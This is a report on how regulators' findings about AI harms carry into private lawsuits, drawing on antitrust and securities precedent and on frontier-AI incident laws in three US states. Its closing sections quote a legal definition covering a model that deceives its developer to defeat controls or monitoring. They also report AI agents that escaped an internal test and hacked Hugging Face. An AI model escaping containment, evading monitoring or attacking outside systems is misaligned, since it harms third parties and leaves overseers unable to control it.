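# How regulators' findings on AI harms would affect private lawsuits and developers' incentives

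## From a regulator's finding to a private lawsuit

When a company breaks the law and harms people, it can face two kinds of legal action. In public enforcement, a regulator, a prosecutor or an attorney general (the chief law officer of a US state) acts against the company, which can lead to a fine or an order to change its conduct. The people harmed can also seek payment through a private lawsuit. Companies often face both. Platt (2020) observes in *"Gatekeeping" in the Dark* that companies targeted by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, often also face private suits over the same conduct, which Platt calls "piggybacking".

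The same could happen with artificial intelligence. California, New York and Illinois now require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain serious incidents, and the European Union has its own AI law. If regulators publicly state that a developer was at fault, injured people may sue on the basis of that statement. The prospect of paying them could lead developers to take more care, but also to tell regulators less.

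### The sequence

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Calder sells a chatbot that pharmacies offer to customers with questions about their medicines.

1. An incident occurs. After an update, the chatbot tells some people on blood thinners to double their dose. Sixty of them suffer serious bleeding, and four die.
2. A regulator learns of it. Calder may make a self-report, which means giving the regulator information about its own incident, whether or not the law requires it. Or a hospital doctor may complain first.
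3. The regulator investigates. It demands test results, logs and internal messages that no patient could get by asking.
4. The regulator makes a finding, a stated conclusion about what a company did or whether it broke the law. Here it concludes that Calder released the update without running dosage tests that the law required, and it fines the company.
5. Someone sues. The daughter of a man who died reads the decision and claims damages. Other families do the same.
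6. The suits end in settlement or judgment. Calder's lawyers estimate what a jury would award, and the company offers money to avoid a trial.
7. Companies adjust. Calder and its rivals revise their estimates of liability exposure, the total a company can expect to pay in fines, damages, settlements and legal costs. Then they change how they test, what they write down and what they report.

Private suits do not always wait for a regulator's finding. In the United States, victims of cartels (secret agreements among competitors, for instance to fix prices) commonly sue while the criminal investigation is still open, according to the US government's contribution to the OECD's *Relationship Between Public and Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2015). In one case it describes, consumers sued companies that ran hop-on, hop-off bus tours in New York after the government had filed its own complaint.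 The companies agreed to pay the consumers $19 million, and later settled with the government for a further $7.5 million of their profits. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) reported that private suits over chatbots were also mounting before the growth in state enforcement that lawyers expected.

The last step is the hardest to predict. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems that act on their own, warns that firms worried about liability sometimes turn to lawyers before safety engineers and then conceal the results of their own investigations, because a frank account of what went wrong would be evidence of negligence. The evidence comes from cyber insurance, so extending it to AI companies is a projection, though a plausible one.

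### Who enforces, who sues, and what each can get

In the United States, the public enforcers are federal agencies, prosecutors and state attorneys general. In EU competition law, they are the European Commission and national authorities. Public enforcers can impose penalties and issue orders. According to the US submission to the OECD, a company that takes part in a cartel can be fined up to $100 million, or twice the cartel's gain or twice the loss it caused if either is larger, and individuals can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Orders can apply to the product itself. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, notes in *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has in some cases obtained the destruction of algorithms that companies developed with unlawfully obtained data.

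Private claimants mostly want money. A US antitrust claimant who wins collects three times the loss plus lawyers' fees, because Congress wanted to make expensive suits worth bringing. The European Union's *Directive 2014/104/EU* (2014), which governs damages claims in competition law, grants full compensation, including lost profit and interest, but nothing more. Some statutes contain a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a breach. Where a statute has none, the claimant must usually rely on general rules such as negligence.

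Calder's fine would go to the government, and the daughter would receive none of it. Public enforcement of EU competition law cannot achieve compensation, according to European Sources Online. US public enforcement sometimes compensates victims. State attorneys general can recover antitrust damages on behalf of their residents, and an FTC settlement over the drug maker Cephalon's conduct made $1.2 billion available to buyers who had overpaid. But US plea agreements in cartel cases rarely require the company to repay its victims, because the victims can sue for triple damages.

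Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives the standard economic argument for keeping both regulation and lawsuits. It compares them by whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, how likely the company is to escape suit, and what each system costs to run. A regulator often knows too little to set the right rule. Lawsuits make use of the company's own knowledge, because a company that expects to pay for harm has reason to look for cheap ways to prevent it. That incentive weakens when victims may never sue or the company may be unable to pay in full. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either alone.

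Suppose skipping the dosage tests will cause $100 million of harm, and the tests would cost $30 million and prevent all of it. Calder has only $50 million, so it can't pay more than that in damages. If victims have a 40 percent chance of suing successfully, then, leaving fines aside, Calder expects to lose 0.4 × $50 million = $20 million by skipping the tests, which is less than the tests would cost. A finding that doubled the victims' chance to 80 percent would raise the expected loss to $40 million, making it cheaper for Calder to run the tests.

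The finding would not, however, raise the $50 million ceiling on what Calder can pay. Calder is partly judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too lightly insured to pay all the damages a court could award. If the tests cost $60 million, they would cost Calder more than it could lose in a suit, however likely the suit was to succeed, so a regulator would have to order them.

### What counts as a finding

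A finding commits a public authority or a court to a conclusion, unlike much of what regulators and companies produce during a case.

Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, according to Rinkerman's article for the Center for Assurance Research and Engineering. The complaint contains allegations, which are only what Florida says it can prove. A private claimant can use its legal theory and follow its leads but cannot cite its allegations as established facts.

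A consent order is a negotiated end to public enforcement, usually without an admission of wrongdoing. In US antitrust decrees, the parties usually accept the judgment without a trial or a ruling on any issue of fact or law, and agree that it is neither an admission nor evidence against anyone. If Calder had signed such an order, the daughter could read the company's promises about its future conduct but would have no official conclusion about what it had done. Other negotiated outcomes do establish wrongdoing. A guilty plea in a US cartel case produces a conviction, which later claimants can use. In Europe, a company can settle with the Commission and still receive a decision that finds an infringement.

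An incident report usually comes from the company or from a user. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends such reports so that regulators can learn about harms and unexpected risks that developers see first, and says the government can keep them confidential to protect proprietary information. An incident report may establish that the chatbot gave out wrong doses without establishing that Calder broke the law, and the families may never see the report if it stays confidential.

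Competition lawyers sort private suits by whether a finding came first. LexisNexis' *UK private competition actions* defines a follow-on suit as one that relies on an authority's infringement decision, and a stand-alone suit as one without such a decision behind it. Here, "follow-on" covers any suit that relies on earlier public enforcement over the same conduct, including a claim based on a consent order, though a consent order gives the claim less support. The European Union directive gives victims a right to compensation whether or not an authority has acted, and in the United States private parties bring most civil antitrust cases outside mergers. The daughter could also have sued Calder the week after the funeral, without waiting for a regulator, but a finding changes her chances of winning and her costs.

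### What a finding gives a claimant

It can supply proof of fault, access to evidence, and notice that there is a claim to bring.

A regulator's finding helps claimants most directly by proving fault. In a US damages suit against a convicted cartel member, the conviction is prima facie evidence, so it establishes the violation unless the defendant rebuts it. According to the US submission to the OECD, claimants then usually need to prove only that they suffered harm and how much. US courts can go further through issue preclusion, which stops a party from contesting an issue it has already lost in court. In the EU, a national competition authority's final decision is conclusive proof of the infringement in that country's courts.

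This matters more where fault is expensive to prove, as it is with AI. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which concerns AI systems that give legal help, points out that because these systems are opaque, plaintiffs can prove fault and causation only with technical experts and costly pre-trial demands for documents, if at all. People who turned to an AI system because they could not afford a lawyer would struggle to pay for these, as would many of Calder's users.

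A claimant who can rely on a regulator's finding of fault may still have to prove that the fault caused harm. In 2020 the European Commission fined the hotel group Meliá over contracts that treated consumers differently according to their nationality or country of residence. A Portuguese consumer association then asked a court to make Meliá hand over documents so that it could prepare a collective claim. According to *Actions for damages for infringements of the competition law provisions* (2026), a digest of case law by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Court ruled in January 2026 that the Commission's decision proved the infringement but did not by itself make it plausible that consumers had lost money or that the infringement was the reason. Similarly, the finding against Calder would establish that the company skipped its tests, but the daughter would still have to show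 that her father followed the chatbot's advice and that the extra dose, rather than his illness or another drug, caused the bleeding.

The Meliá ruling set a low bar for access to evidence. To get documents, the association only had to persuade the judge that it was reasonable to assume infringement, harm and a causal link between them. It did not have to show that its claim was more likely right than wrong. The infringement decision was enough for the first requirement and could contain useful indications of harm and causation. The bar is low because the defendant often holds all the proof, and this applies to an AI developer's logs as much as to a cartel's emails. The Court has also held that judges may order a company to compile new documents from data it already has.

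American claimants get less help from the authority itself. Private parties have generally failed to obtain the antitrust agencies' investigative files. But they can use the public record of a litigated case, which includes hearings, written opinions and much of the evidence, and they can demand documents from the defendant. A finding helps them decide which documents to request. The decision against Calder identifies the missing dosage tests, so the daughter's lawyers can request the test records for that update and the messages about skipping the tests.

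Alerting people that they may have a claim may be the benefit of a finding that differs most between AI and older fields. A patient who bled might blame himself for miscounting his pills. The NTIA observes that people harmed by an AI system may struggle to prove that it played a part, or even to recognise that it did. One group commenting to the agency on discrimination claims added that a person may not know whether anyone used an AI system in the decision. For such people, a published finding is the first sign that they have a claim.

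Notice also affects when the time limit for suing begins. In EU competition law, it cannot begin until the infringement has ended and claimants know, or reasonably should know, what they need to bring a claim. In the trucks cartel case, the Commission issued a press release in July 2016 and a fuller summary in April 2017. The Court of Justice counted from the summary because the press release did not seem to identify the infringers, the period and the products as precisely. Where a national authority's decision binds courts only once it is final, the time limit does not begin until any appeal has ended and the outcome has been published. A vague announcement about an AI incident could therefore leave victims unsure whether they have a claim and how long they have to bring it.

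### Why antitrust and securities law are the main comparisons

Most of what researchers know about follow-on suits comes from antitrust and securities law, because these fields have long records of public and private cases over the same conduct. Private parties filed 844 antitrust cases in US federal district courts in 2014, and private suits frequently follow the Justice Department's cartel prosecutions. The Supreme Court has called private securities suits "a necessary supplement" to the SEC's own action. Toll and Eisenkraft, lawyers who bring such suits, quote the phrase with approval in *Critical Role Played by Private Enforcement of Securities Laws*. The European record is shorter. *Competition Law (Private Enforcement)*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, describes both follow-on and stand-alone damages suits as rarely heard of in the EU before 2005.

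Both fields deal with financial losses, unlike an AI injury such as Calder's. A cartel's customers overpaid and a misled shareholder lost money on a stock, and economists can estimate either sum from prices. EU law even presumes that a cartel caused harm unless the defendant shows otherwise. A court has no similar shortcut for deciding whether a chatbot's advice killed a particular man.

Harms also differ in how alike their victims are. Thousands of buyers who paid the same inflated price can join in a class action, one suit on behalf of many people with similar claims. In most class actions for damages, US federal courts require the questions that members share to outweigh those specific to each member. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court said that certain securities and antitrust cases readily meet this test. It then rejected a proposed class of people exposed to asbestos,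 whose exposures, illnesses and smoking histories varied widely, and urged caution where individual stakes are high and class members differ greatly. It did not rule out class actions over physical injury. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, thought the differences mattered less once the companies had agreed to pay, and cited an estimate that 61 cents of every dollar spent on asbestos litigation went to the legal process itself.

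Not all of these differences make a finding less valuable. Someone overcharged $40 by a cartel will not sue alone, but a bereaved family's claim may be large enough to attract a lawyer without a class. In *Coattail Class Actions*, Erichson judged that earlier government litigation substantially raises a class action's chance of success, and he thought much of his analysis also applied to individual suits. Selection may explain part of this pattern, since governments tend to pursue the cases with the best evidence, and private suits over those would do better anyway.

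Not all AI disputes look like Calder's. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) examined 559 US federal court opinions involving AI and classed 86 as consumer protection, a category that includes misleading claims to customers and investors. Only 38 concerned harmful conduct such as negligence. The count leaves out state courts and suits that never produced an opinion, so it is weak evidence of how often AI injures people. But where an AI company has misled thousands of investors in the same way, the antitrust and securities record is a close guide to the effect of a regulator's finding. For physical injury, estimates from that record need to be adjusted because causation is harder to prove and victims may have to sue one by one.

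## How much weight courts give a regulator's finding

A finding can settle the question of fault before a private trial begins, or it can be one piece of evidence among many. Some official documents prove nothing in court. The table ranks what public enforcement produces by how much weight it carries in a later US damages suit.

| What the claimant has | Force in a later US damages suit |
|---|---|
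| Court judgment after a trial, or a criminal conviction | Usually stops the company from contesting the issues the court had to decide |
| Formal agency decision after a hearing | Can have the same effect if the agency worked much as a court does |
| Published investigation report | Evidence of the facts in it, which the company may rebut |
| Consent order without an admission | Does not establish fault, and judges usually exclude it as proof of fault |
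| Complaint | Allegations only, though in antitrust a federal complaint pauses the time limit for private suits |
| Confidential self-report | None while it stays secret, but potentially strong evidence if a claimant obtains it |

Under federal evidence rules, a claimant can use a company's own statements against it. If Calder told the regulator in a letter that it had skipped the dosage tests, that letter would therefore be better proof than anything in a complaint. The letter still ranks last because the families will rarely see it and legislators can bar its use in court.

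The weight courts give a finding depends more on the procedure that produced it than on its wording. Suppose the regulator writes that Calder skipped tests the law required. If the regulator proved this at a trial, the statement belongs in the top row. If Calder fought the charge before an administrative judge and lost, it belongs in the second row, and if investigators published it at the end of their inquiry, the third.

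### When a company cannot contest an issue again

A judgment gets its force from issue preclusion. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, a ruling on private suits against Google in New York, lists four conditions:

1. The same issue came up in the earlier case.
2. The parties actually litigated it, and the court decided it.
3. The company had a full and fair opportunity to contest it.
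4. The decision on that issue was necessary to a valid and final judgment.

The claimant must prove these conditions, except that the company must prove it lacked a fair opportunity. The fourth condition excludes side remarks. If a judge held Calder liable for skipping the tests and added that its staff had ignored complaints, only the conclusion about the tests would bind Calder later.

US courts once let only the parties to a case rely on its outcome in later cases. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court let new claimants do so too. Leo Shore, a shareholder, had sued Parklane over a statement it sent to shareholders about a merger. Before his case came to trial, the SEC sued over the same statement. A judge heard the SEC's case without a jury and found the statement materially false and misleading, and an appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court let Shore rely on that finding,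 although he had taken no part in the SEC's case and Parklane would otherwise have had a jury decide the issue.

The Court also told trial judges to refuse preclusion where it would be unfair. A judge might refuse if the claimant could easily have joined the first case but waited to see who won, or if the company had little reason to fight hard because the stakes were small and later suits were hard to foresee. A judge might also refuse if earlier judgments conflict, or if the first case lacked procedures that could have changed the result. None of these grounds helped Parklane. Shore probably could not have joined the SEC's suit, and the company had every reason to defend itself.

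The weight a court gives a regulator's finding against an AI developer could depend on how much the developer had at stake in the hearing. A developer that lost a hearing over a $10,000 fine for a late incident report could argue that a full defence would have cost more than the fine, and a judge might agree. A developer that had fought an order to withdraw its main product could not make that argument.

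Issue preclusion also binds only those who had a chance to be heard in the earlier case. If Parklane had beaten the SEC, Shore could still have pressed his own claim. Calder faces suits from sixty injured patients or their families. A loss to the regulator at trial could settle the question of its fault in all sixty suits, but after a win it would still have to defend each one.

Agency decisions can also be binding. The Supreme Court has allowed this where an agency acts like a court, deciding disputed facts after both sides have had an adequate chance to present their case. In *B&B Hardware v. Hargis* (2015), it applied the principle to a board of the US trademark office. A company can't avoid the finding by showing that the agency was wrong, because, as Castel explains, the second court does not review the first decision.

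Some agencies now have to take their cases to court instead of deciding them internally. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants are entitled to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. A judgment after a jury trial has more force than an agency decision, but it may give later claimants less to use, because juries often return a verdict without saying which facts they accepted.

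State courts follow their own rules on preclusion. In 1995, Florida's Supreme Court refused to abandon the older rule that issue preclusion applies only if both sides were bound by the first case. So even if the state's attorney general proved the allegations against OpenAI in a Florida court, private claimants there probably could not use issue preclusion to hold the company to that result.

### The extra rules in antitrust

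Section 5 of the Clayton Act makes cartel convictions prima facie evidence in private antitrust suits, and it gives the same effect to final judgments in civil antitrust cases that the federal government wins. It does not cover cases won by state attorneys general. It also exempts consent judgments that a court enters before anyone has testified. This exemption rewards companies for settling early, because private claimants then cannot use the judgment as prima facie evidence.

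Issue preclusion, where available, helps a claimant more because the company cannot rebut the finding. In 1980 Congress amended section 5 to make clear that it does not limit preclusion, but denied preclusive effect to the FTC's antitrust findings. After a contested FTC decision, an antitrust claimant may therefore have to prove again what the agency already found, whereas a Justice Department win in court can bind the defendant.

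Section 5 also pauses the time limit for private antitrust suits, normally four years, while a federal government case over the same matter is pending and for one year afterwards. Someone whose claim arose in March 2020 would ordinarily have to sue by March 2024. If the government sued in March 2023 and its case ended in March 2026, that person would have until March 2027. Because the pause begins when the government files its complaint, the complaint can help claimants even though it proves nothing.

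Ordinary negligence claims generally have no such pause. In California, the daughter of the man who died would have two years to sue over his death. If the regulator took three years to decide, she would have to sue before the decision or lose her claim, though she could then ask the judge to put the case on hold.

### Using a report or a safety law to prove fault

An investigation report is hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof that its contents are true. US courts normally exclude hearsay, but Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) lets a civil jury hear factual findings from a legally authorised investigation unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. To decide whether they are, judges consider how soon the investigation took place, the investigator's skill, whether there was a hearing and whether the investigator had a motive to favour one side.

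The leading case shows that a report can hurt claimants too. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the spouses of two Navy pilots killed in a training crash blamed an engine fault. The manufacturers wanted the jury to read a Navy investigator's conclusion that pilot error was the most probable cause. The Supreme Court held that the exception covers an investigator's conclusions and opinions if they rest on a factual investigation and are trustworthy. It left open whether the exception covers legal conclusions, which many lower courts exclude. A jury in the daughter's case might therefore read that Calder ran no dosage tests but not that Calder violated the statute. For some kinds of accident, Congress has barred investigators' conclusions from damages suits.

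States differ on whether proof that a company broke a safety law also proves that it was negligent. Under the standard form of the rule, called negligence per se, a company that breaks a safety statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute aims to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect the kind of person who was hurt. In California, the violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the company can rebut by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. Some other courts treat a violation of certain rules only as evidence of negligence.

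Even when a breach is clear, a claim can fail because of the law's purpose. In *Gorris v. Scott*, an 1874 English case, a shipowner ignored an order to keep animals in pens, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the order was meant to stop disease from spreading, so its breach did not help the claimant. A law that requires dosage tests clearly protects patients like the daughter's father, but a law that requires developers to tell the government about catastrophic risks might not. A finding that Calder had broken the second law could therefore fail to help the daughter's claim.

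With the right kind of statute, the two rules work together. Issue preclusion would stop Calder from denying that it skipped the tests, and negligence per se would make that omission negligent, so the daughter would still have to prove causation. How far existing AI laws allow this depends on what each legislature has said about private suits.

### The European rules

In EU competition law, an agency's decision can bind a court without any trial. Article 16 of Regulation 1/2003 forbids national courts to contradict a European Commission decision about the same conduct. They must also avoid conflict with a decision the Commission is still considering, and may pause their own cases to do so. The Court of Justice held in *Heureka v. Google* (2024) that a Commission decision binds even while the company is appealing it.

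The Commission has relied on this rule itself. After fining four lift manufacturers for running a cartel, it sued them in Brussels for the extra cost of lifts in EU buildings. The companies objected that the Commission was using its own decision as evidence against them. In *Otis* (2012), the Court of Justice found no unfairness, because the companies could challenge the decision before the EU courts and the national judge would still decide whether the cartel had caused a loss.

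Decisions by national competition authorities bind fewer courts. Article 9 of the damages directive makes a final decision conclusive only in the authority's own country. Courts elsewhere in the EU must accept it as at least prima facie evidence, but a company might still be free to argue its case again there.

A negotiated outcome can also help European claimants more than American ones. The Commission sometimes closes a case by accepting a company's commitments without finding an infringement. In *Gasorba* (2017), the Court of Justice said that national courts must take such a decision into account and may treat the Commission's preliminary assessment as prima facie evidence. A US consent decree entered before any testimony does not count as prima facie evidence under section 5.

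A European competition regulator's decision thus carries more weight in private suits than most American agency decisions do, and judges have no general discretion to set it aside as unfair. But these rules apply only to competition law, so they would not cover Calder's wrong doses. For those, the EU's new Product Liability Directive relies on presumptions instead.

### The Google advertising-technology litigation

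A series of cases against Google is the clearest recent example of how a finding from a government enforcement case carries over into private suits. Websites that sell advertising space use an ad server to manage it and an ad exchange to auction it in real time. Google's ad server is DoubleClick for Publishers, and its ad exchange is AdX.

Private claimants sued Google first, and by August 2021 their cases were before Judge Castel in New York. The Justice Department and eight states sued in Virginia in January 2023, and nine more states joined later. Google tried and failed to move the government's case to New York, arguing that the cases were "substantively identical". Castel later quoted that phrase when he ruled against Google.

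Judge Leonie Brinkema tried the Virginia case without a jury, hearing 39 live witnesses over 15 days. On April 17, 2025, she issued a 115-page opinion. She found that Google had monopolised the worldwide markets for ad servers and ad exchanges and had unlawfully tied the two products together, so that websites that wanted real-time bids from AdX effectively had to use Google's ad server. She also found four other practices anticompetitive:

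- AdX got the first chance to buy each space.
- AdX could see competing exchanges' bids before making its own.
- AdX cut its fee when it faced strong competing bids.
- Google later stopped websites from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges.

The government won only part of its case. Brinkema rejected its claim about a third market, for advertiser networks, and did not find Google's purchases of DoubleClick and Admeld anticompetitive.

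On October 27, 2025, Castel decided which of these conclusions bind Google in the private cases. The answer varied with the claimant.

| Claimant | What Google can no longer contest |
|---|---|
| Publishers using AdX, Gannett and the Daily Mail | The two worldwide markets, Google's monopoly power in them, the unlawful tying and all four other practices |
| Inform, an online video publisher | The same, except for the rule on minimum prices |
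| Advertisers | Only that the two worldwide markets exist |
| Publishers using AdSense, Google's simpler service for small websites | Nothing |

The gaps arose because the claims differed from the government's case. Inform had not relied on the minimum-price rule in its complaint. One of the two named advertisers had stopped buying ads before that rule existed, and the other's claim was on hold for arbitration. The AdSense publishers' claims concerned different markets, and they accepted that the Virginia findings did not establish any element of their case. The ruling also left out Google's parent, Alphabet, and its affiliate YouTube, which some claimants had sued but the government had not.

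For similar reasons, a finding might not help some people harmed by an AI system. A finding about one update of Calder's chatbot would not prove fault in the previous version. A finding against a pharmacy that offered the chatbot would not bind Calder, because Calder would have had no chance to contest it.

Google objected that appeals courts in Virginia and New York word the test for unlawful tying differently, but Castel replied that the same federal statute governs both and that minor differences in applying it do not prevent preclusion. Google also objected that the claimants had mostly alleged a US market, whereas Brinkema found a worldwide one, so Castel invited the claimants to amend their complaints and then allowed the amendments. Google also pointed to evidence that had emerged in New York too late for the Virginia trial, but did not show that this evidence would have changed the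 outcome.

A harder question was whether the Virginia decision was final. Brinkema had not yet decided on remedies, so there was no final judgment for Google to appeal. Castel held that her decision on liability was firm enough to count as final. If an appeals court reverses it, Google can ask him to reopen any judgment that relied on it, so claimants could win at trial and then lose the basis of their victory.

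The form of Brinkema's decision also helped the claimants. DLA Piper's *New York federal court applies broad preclusive effect* (2025) stresses that she tried the case without a jury and made specific findings. A jury might have found monopolisation without saying which practices it condemned, and Castel might then have been unable to apply preclusion to any one of them. Regulators' AI findings would be more useful in private suits if they stated separately what the developer did, which duty it broke and which versions of the product were involved.

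Earlier claimants got less from government victories than the plaintiffs in the Google ad cases, according to three Holland & Knight lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government (*Google Ad Cases Show How Binding Government Judgments Shape MDLs*, 2026). In private suits against Microsoft in the early 2000s, an appeals court limited preclusion to findings that were "critical and essential" to the government's judgment. In Discover's suit against Visa, the judge accepted certain findings but refused to bind Visa to 81 other statements. The lawyers consider the Google ruling a striking departure from this caution and expect it to push defendants towards settlement.

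### From liability to damages

The claimants still had to prove that Google's conduct had injured them and by how much. Most also needed to sue as a class. In a second *Opinion and Order* in December 2025, Castel approved a class of publishers that used AdX but rejected the proposed classes of AdSense publishers and advertisers. The AdX class has an estimated 4,986 members and claims $1.717 billion, an average of about $344,000 each. The proposed AdSense class had 712,807 members and claimed $530.8 million, or about $745 each.

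Few businesses would sue Google alone over $745, even though antitrust law would triple it. The AdSense publishers had no binding finding to rely on, and after this ruling they had no way to share the cost of proving their case without one. Their class failed because the only publisher offering to represent it had made 99.99 percent of its sales through DoubleClick for Publishers. That set it apart from the other members and undercut their theory that AdSense customers had no other ad server to use. The advertisers' representative had used Google's service for about three months in 2016, before some of the conduct at issue.

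In September 2026, Brinkema ordered Google to change its business in the government's case but did not order the breakup the government wanted (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). The order requires Google to connect its products with those of rivals (US Department of Justice, *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google*, 2026). In October the two sides were still arguing over the wording of the judgment, including how much time Google should get to open AdX to rivals (Rijo, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, 2026).

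On September 30, 2026, Castel cleared the damages claims in New York for jury trials, according to Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026). The AdX class can seek about $1.7 billion, USA Today Co. (formerly Gannett) about $900 million and the Daily Mail's owner about $600 million. Trebling would raise a full award to the class alone to about $5.2 billion. Google said it would defend the remaining claims in court. It then asked Castel to pause a scheduled trial while it appealed the government's win, and the claimants opposed the delay, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. A year after the preclusion ruling, the pressure to settle that the Holland & Knight lawyers expected had not ended these claimants' cases.

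The Virginia judgment also led new claimants to sue. Six competing advertising-technology companies sued after the government's win, according to Law360's *In re: Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. PubMatic's *Consolidated Amended Complaint* (2026) lists OpenX, Magnite and Equativ among the claimants. The publisher of the *Los Angeles Times* sued in February 2026.

Google mainly argues that its rivals waited too long to sue. The Clayton Act paused the four-year limit when the government sued on January 24, 2023, but a pause cannot revive an expired claim, so a rival whose claim arose before January 24, 2019 would be too late unless another rule extends its time. Google says its competitors had known about its policies for years. According to Law360, the rivals replied in May 2026 that Castel had already rejected such arguments against other claimants.

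Few AI claimants would start from as strong a position as the publishers, who had been suing for years before the Virginia judgment and had gathered their own evidence. The government's case also closely matched theirs. The daughter would have none of these advantages unless the regulator's case against Calder happened to cover the facts of her father's death.

### Why companies settle without admitting anything

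The Google cases also show what a company risks by fighting a regulator and losing. Most companies can avoid that risk by agreeing to a consent order. Since the parties settle before a court decides the facts, no issue has been "actually litigated", and preclusion normally cannot apply. Federal evidence rules also generally stop a claimant from using a settlement to prove that the settled claim was valid. Settling can also preserve insurance coverage, because many policies for directors and officers exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a final court ruling that it occurred.

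A company may therefore pay a regulator more than the expected fine in exchange for an order with no admission. Regulators accept these terms because they get money and a change in conduct quickly, without paying for a trial or risking a loss. Private claimants, who take no part in the negotiation, lose a finding they could have used.

In 2011, the SEC and Citigroup agreed to a $285 million settlement over claims that the bank had misled investors about a mortgage investment. Judge Jed Rakoff refused to approve it, objecting that because Citigroup had admitted nothing, he had no established facts to judge the settlement by and investors had no finding to rely on in their own suits. In 2014, an appeals court ruled that he had demanded too much. It held that a judge reviewing a consent decree should check that it is fair and reasonable, but need not establish whether the allegations are true.

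A regulator's order may give claimants little help even if it contains "findings." When the SEC settles a case through its own administrative process, its order usually describes what the company did and calls the description findings, but it also states that the company neither admits nor denies them. Claimants can use such an order to decide what to investigate. Some judges let them repeat its contents in a complaint, while others strike those passages.

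In 2013, the SEC's chair announced that the agency would require admissions of wrongdoing in certain cases. That year, JPMorgan Chase admitted breaking securities law as part of a $200 million settlement over trading losses in London. Such admissions have remained rare.

Under a policy adopted in 1972, which critics call a gag rule, a company that settles with the SEC without admitting the allegations must also agree not to deny them in public. The SEC refused to change the policy in January 2024. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a general challenge to it but left room for challenges to particular uses. The policy affects a company's public relations more than it affects private claimants, because the SEC's standard terms let the company dispute the facts in any lawsuit to which the SEC is not a party. Calder could sign such an agreement and still deny the allegations in court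 when the daughter sued.

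## What AI laws let regulators find and claimants use

A regulator can find a developer at fault only if a law imposed a duty on the developer. In the United States, the laws written for the most capable AI models mainly require developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report certain incidents. They give injured people no right to sue over a breach. European law will help claimants more, mostly through new rules on defective products.

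### Three similar state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) came first and took effect on January 1, 2026. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* became final on March 27, 2026, when the governor signed an amendment replacing the earlier text (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed on July 6 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier AI models. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

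All three apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to report.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
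| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, on the same test |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Can the public request the report? | No | No | No |
| Private right of action | None created for victims | Expressly ruled out | Expressly ruled out |

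Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely resembles the other two, and the Illinois Senate GOP (2026) confirms the law's 72-hour deadline. The other Illinois details here come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed seven weeks before the governor signed the act.

### What developers must report

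The three laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

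A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

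Calder's chatbot seriously injured sixty people, which is enough to meet the numerical threshold. But bad advice about blood thinners is not a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from control, and would be hard to call an assault. Calder would probably have nothing to report under these laws, even if it had trained a model large enough to count as a frontier developer. A finding against it would have to be made under another law, such as one on consumer protection or medical devices.

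### Testing the definition on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on two of its models had escaped an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) checked the incident against the shared definition. They found that the kinds of event that require death, injury or catastrophic damage did not apply. That left deception, which a developer has to report only if every part of the definition is met.

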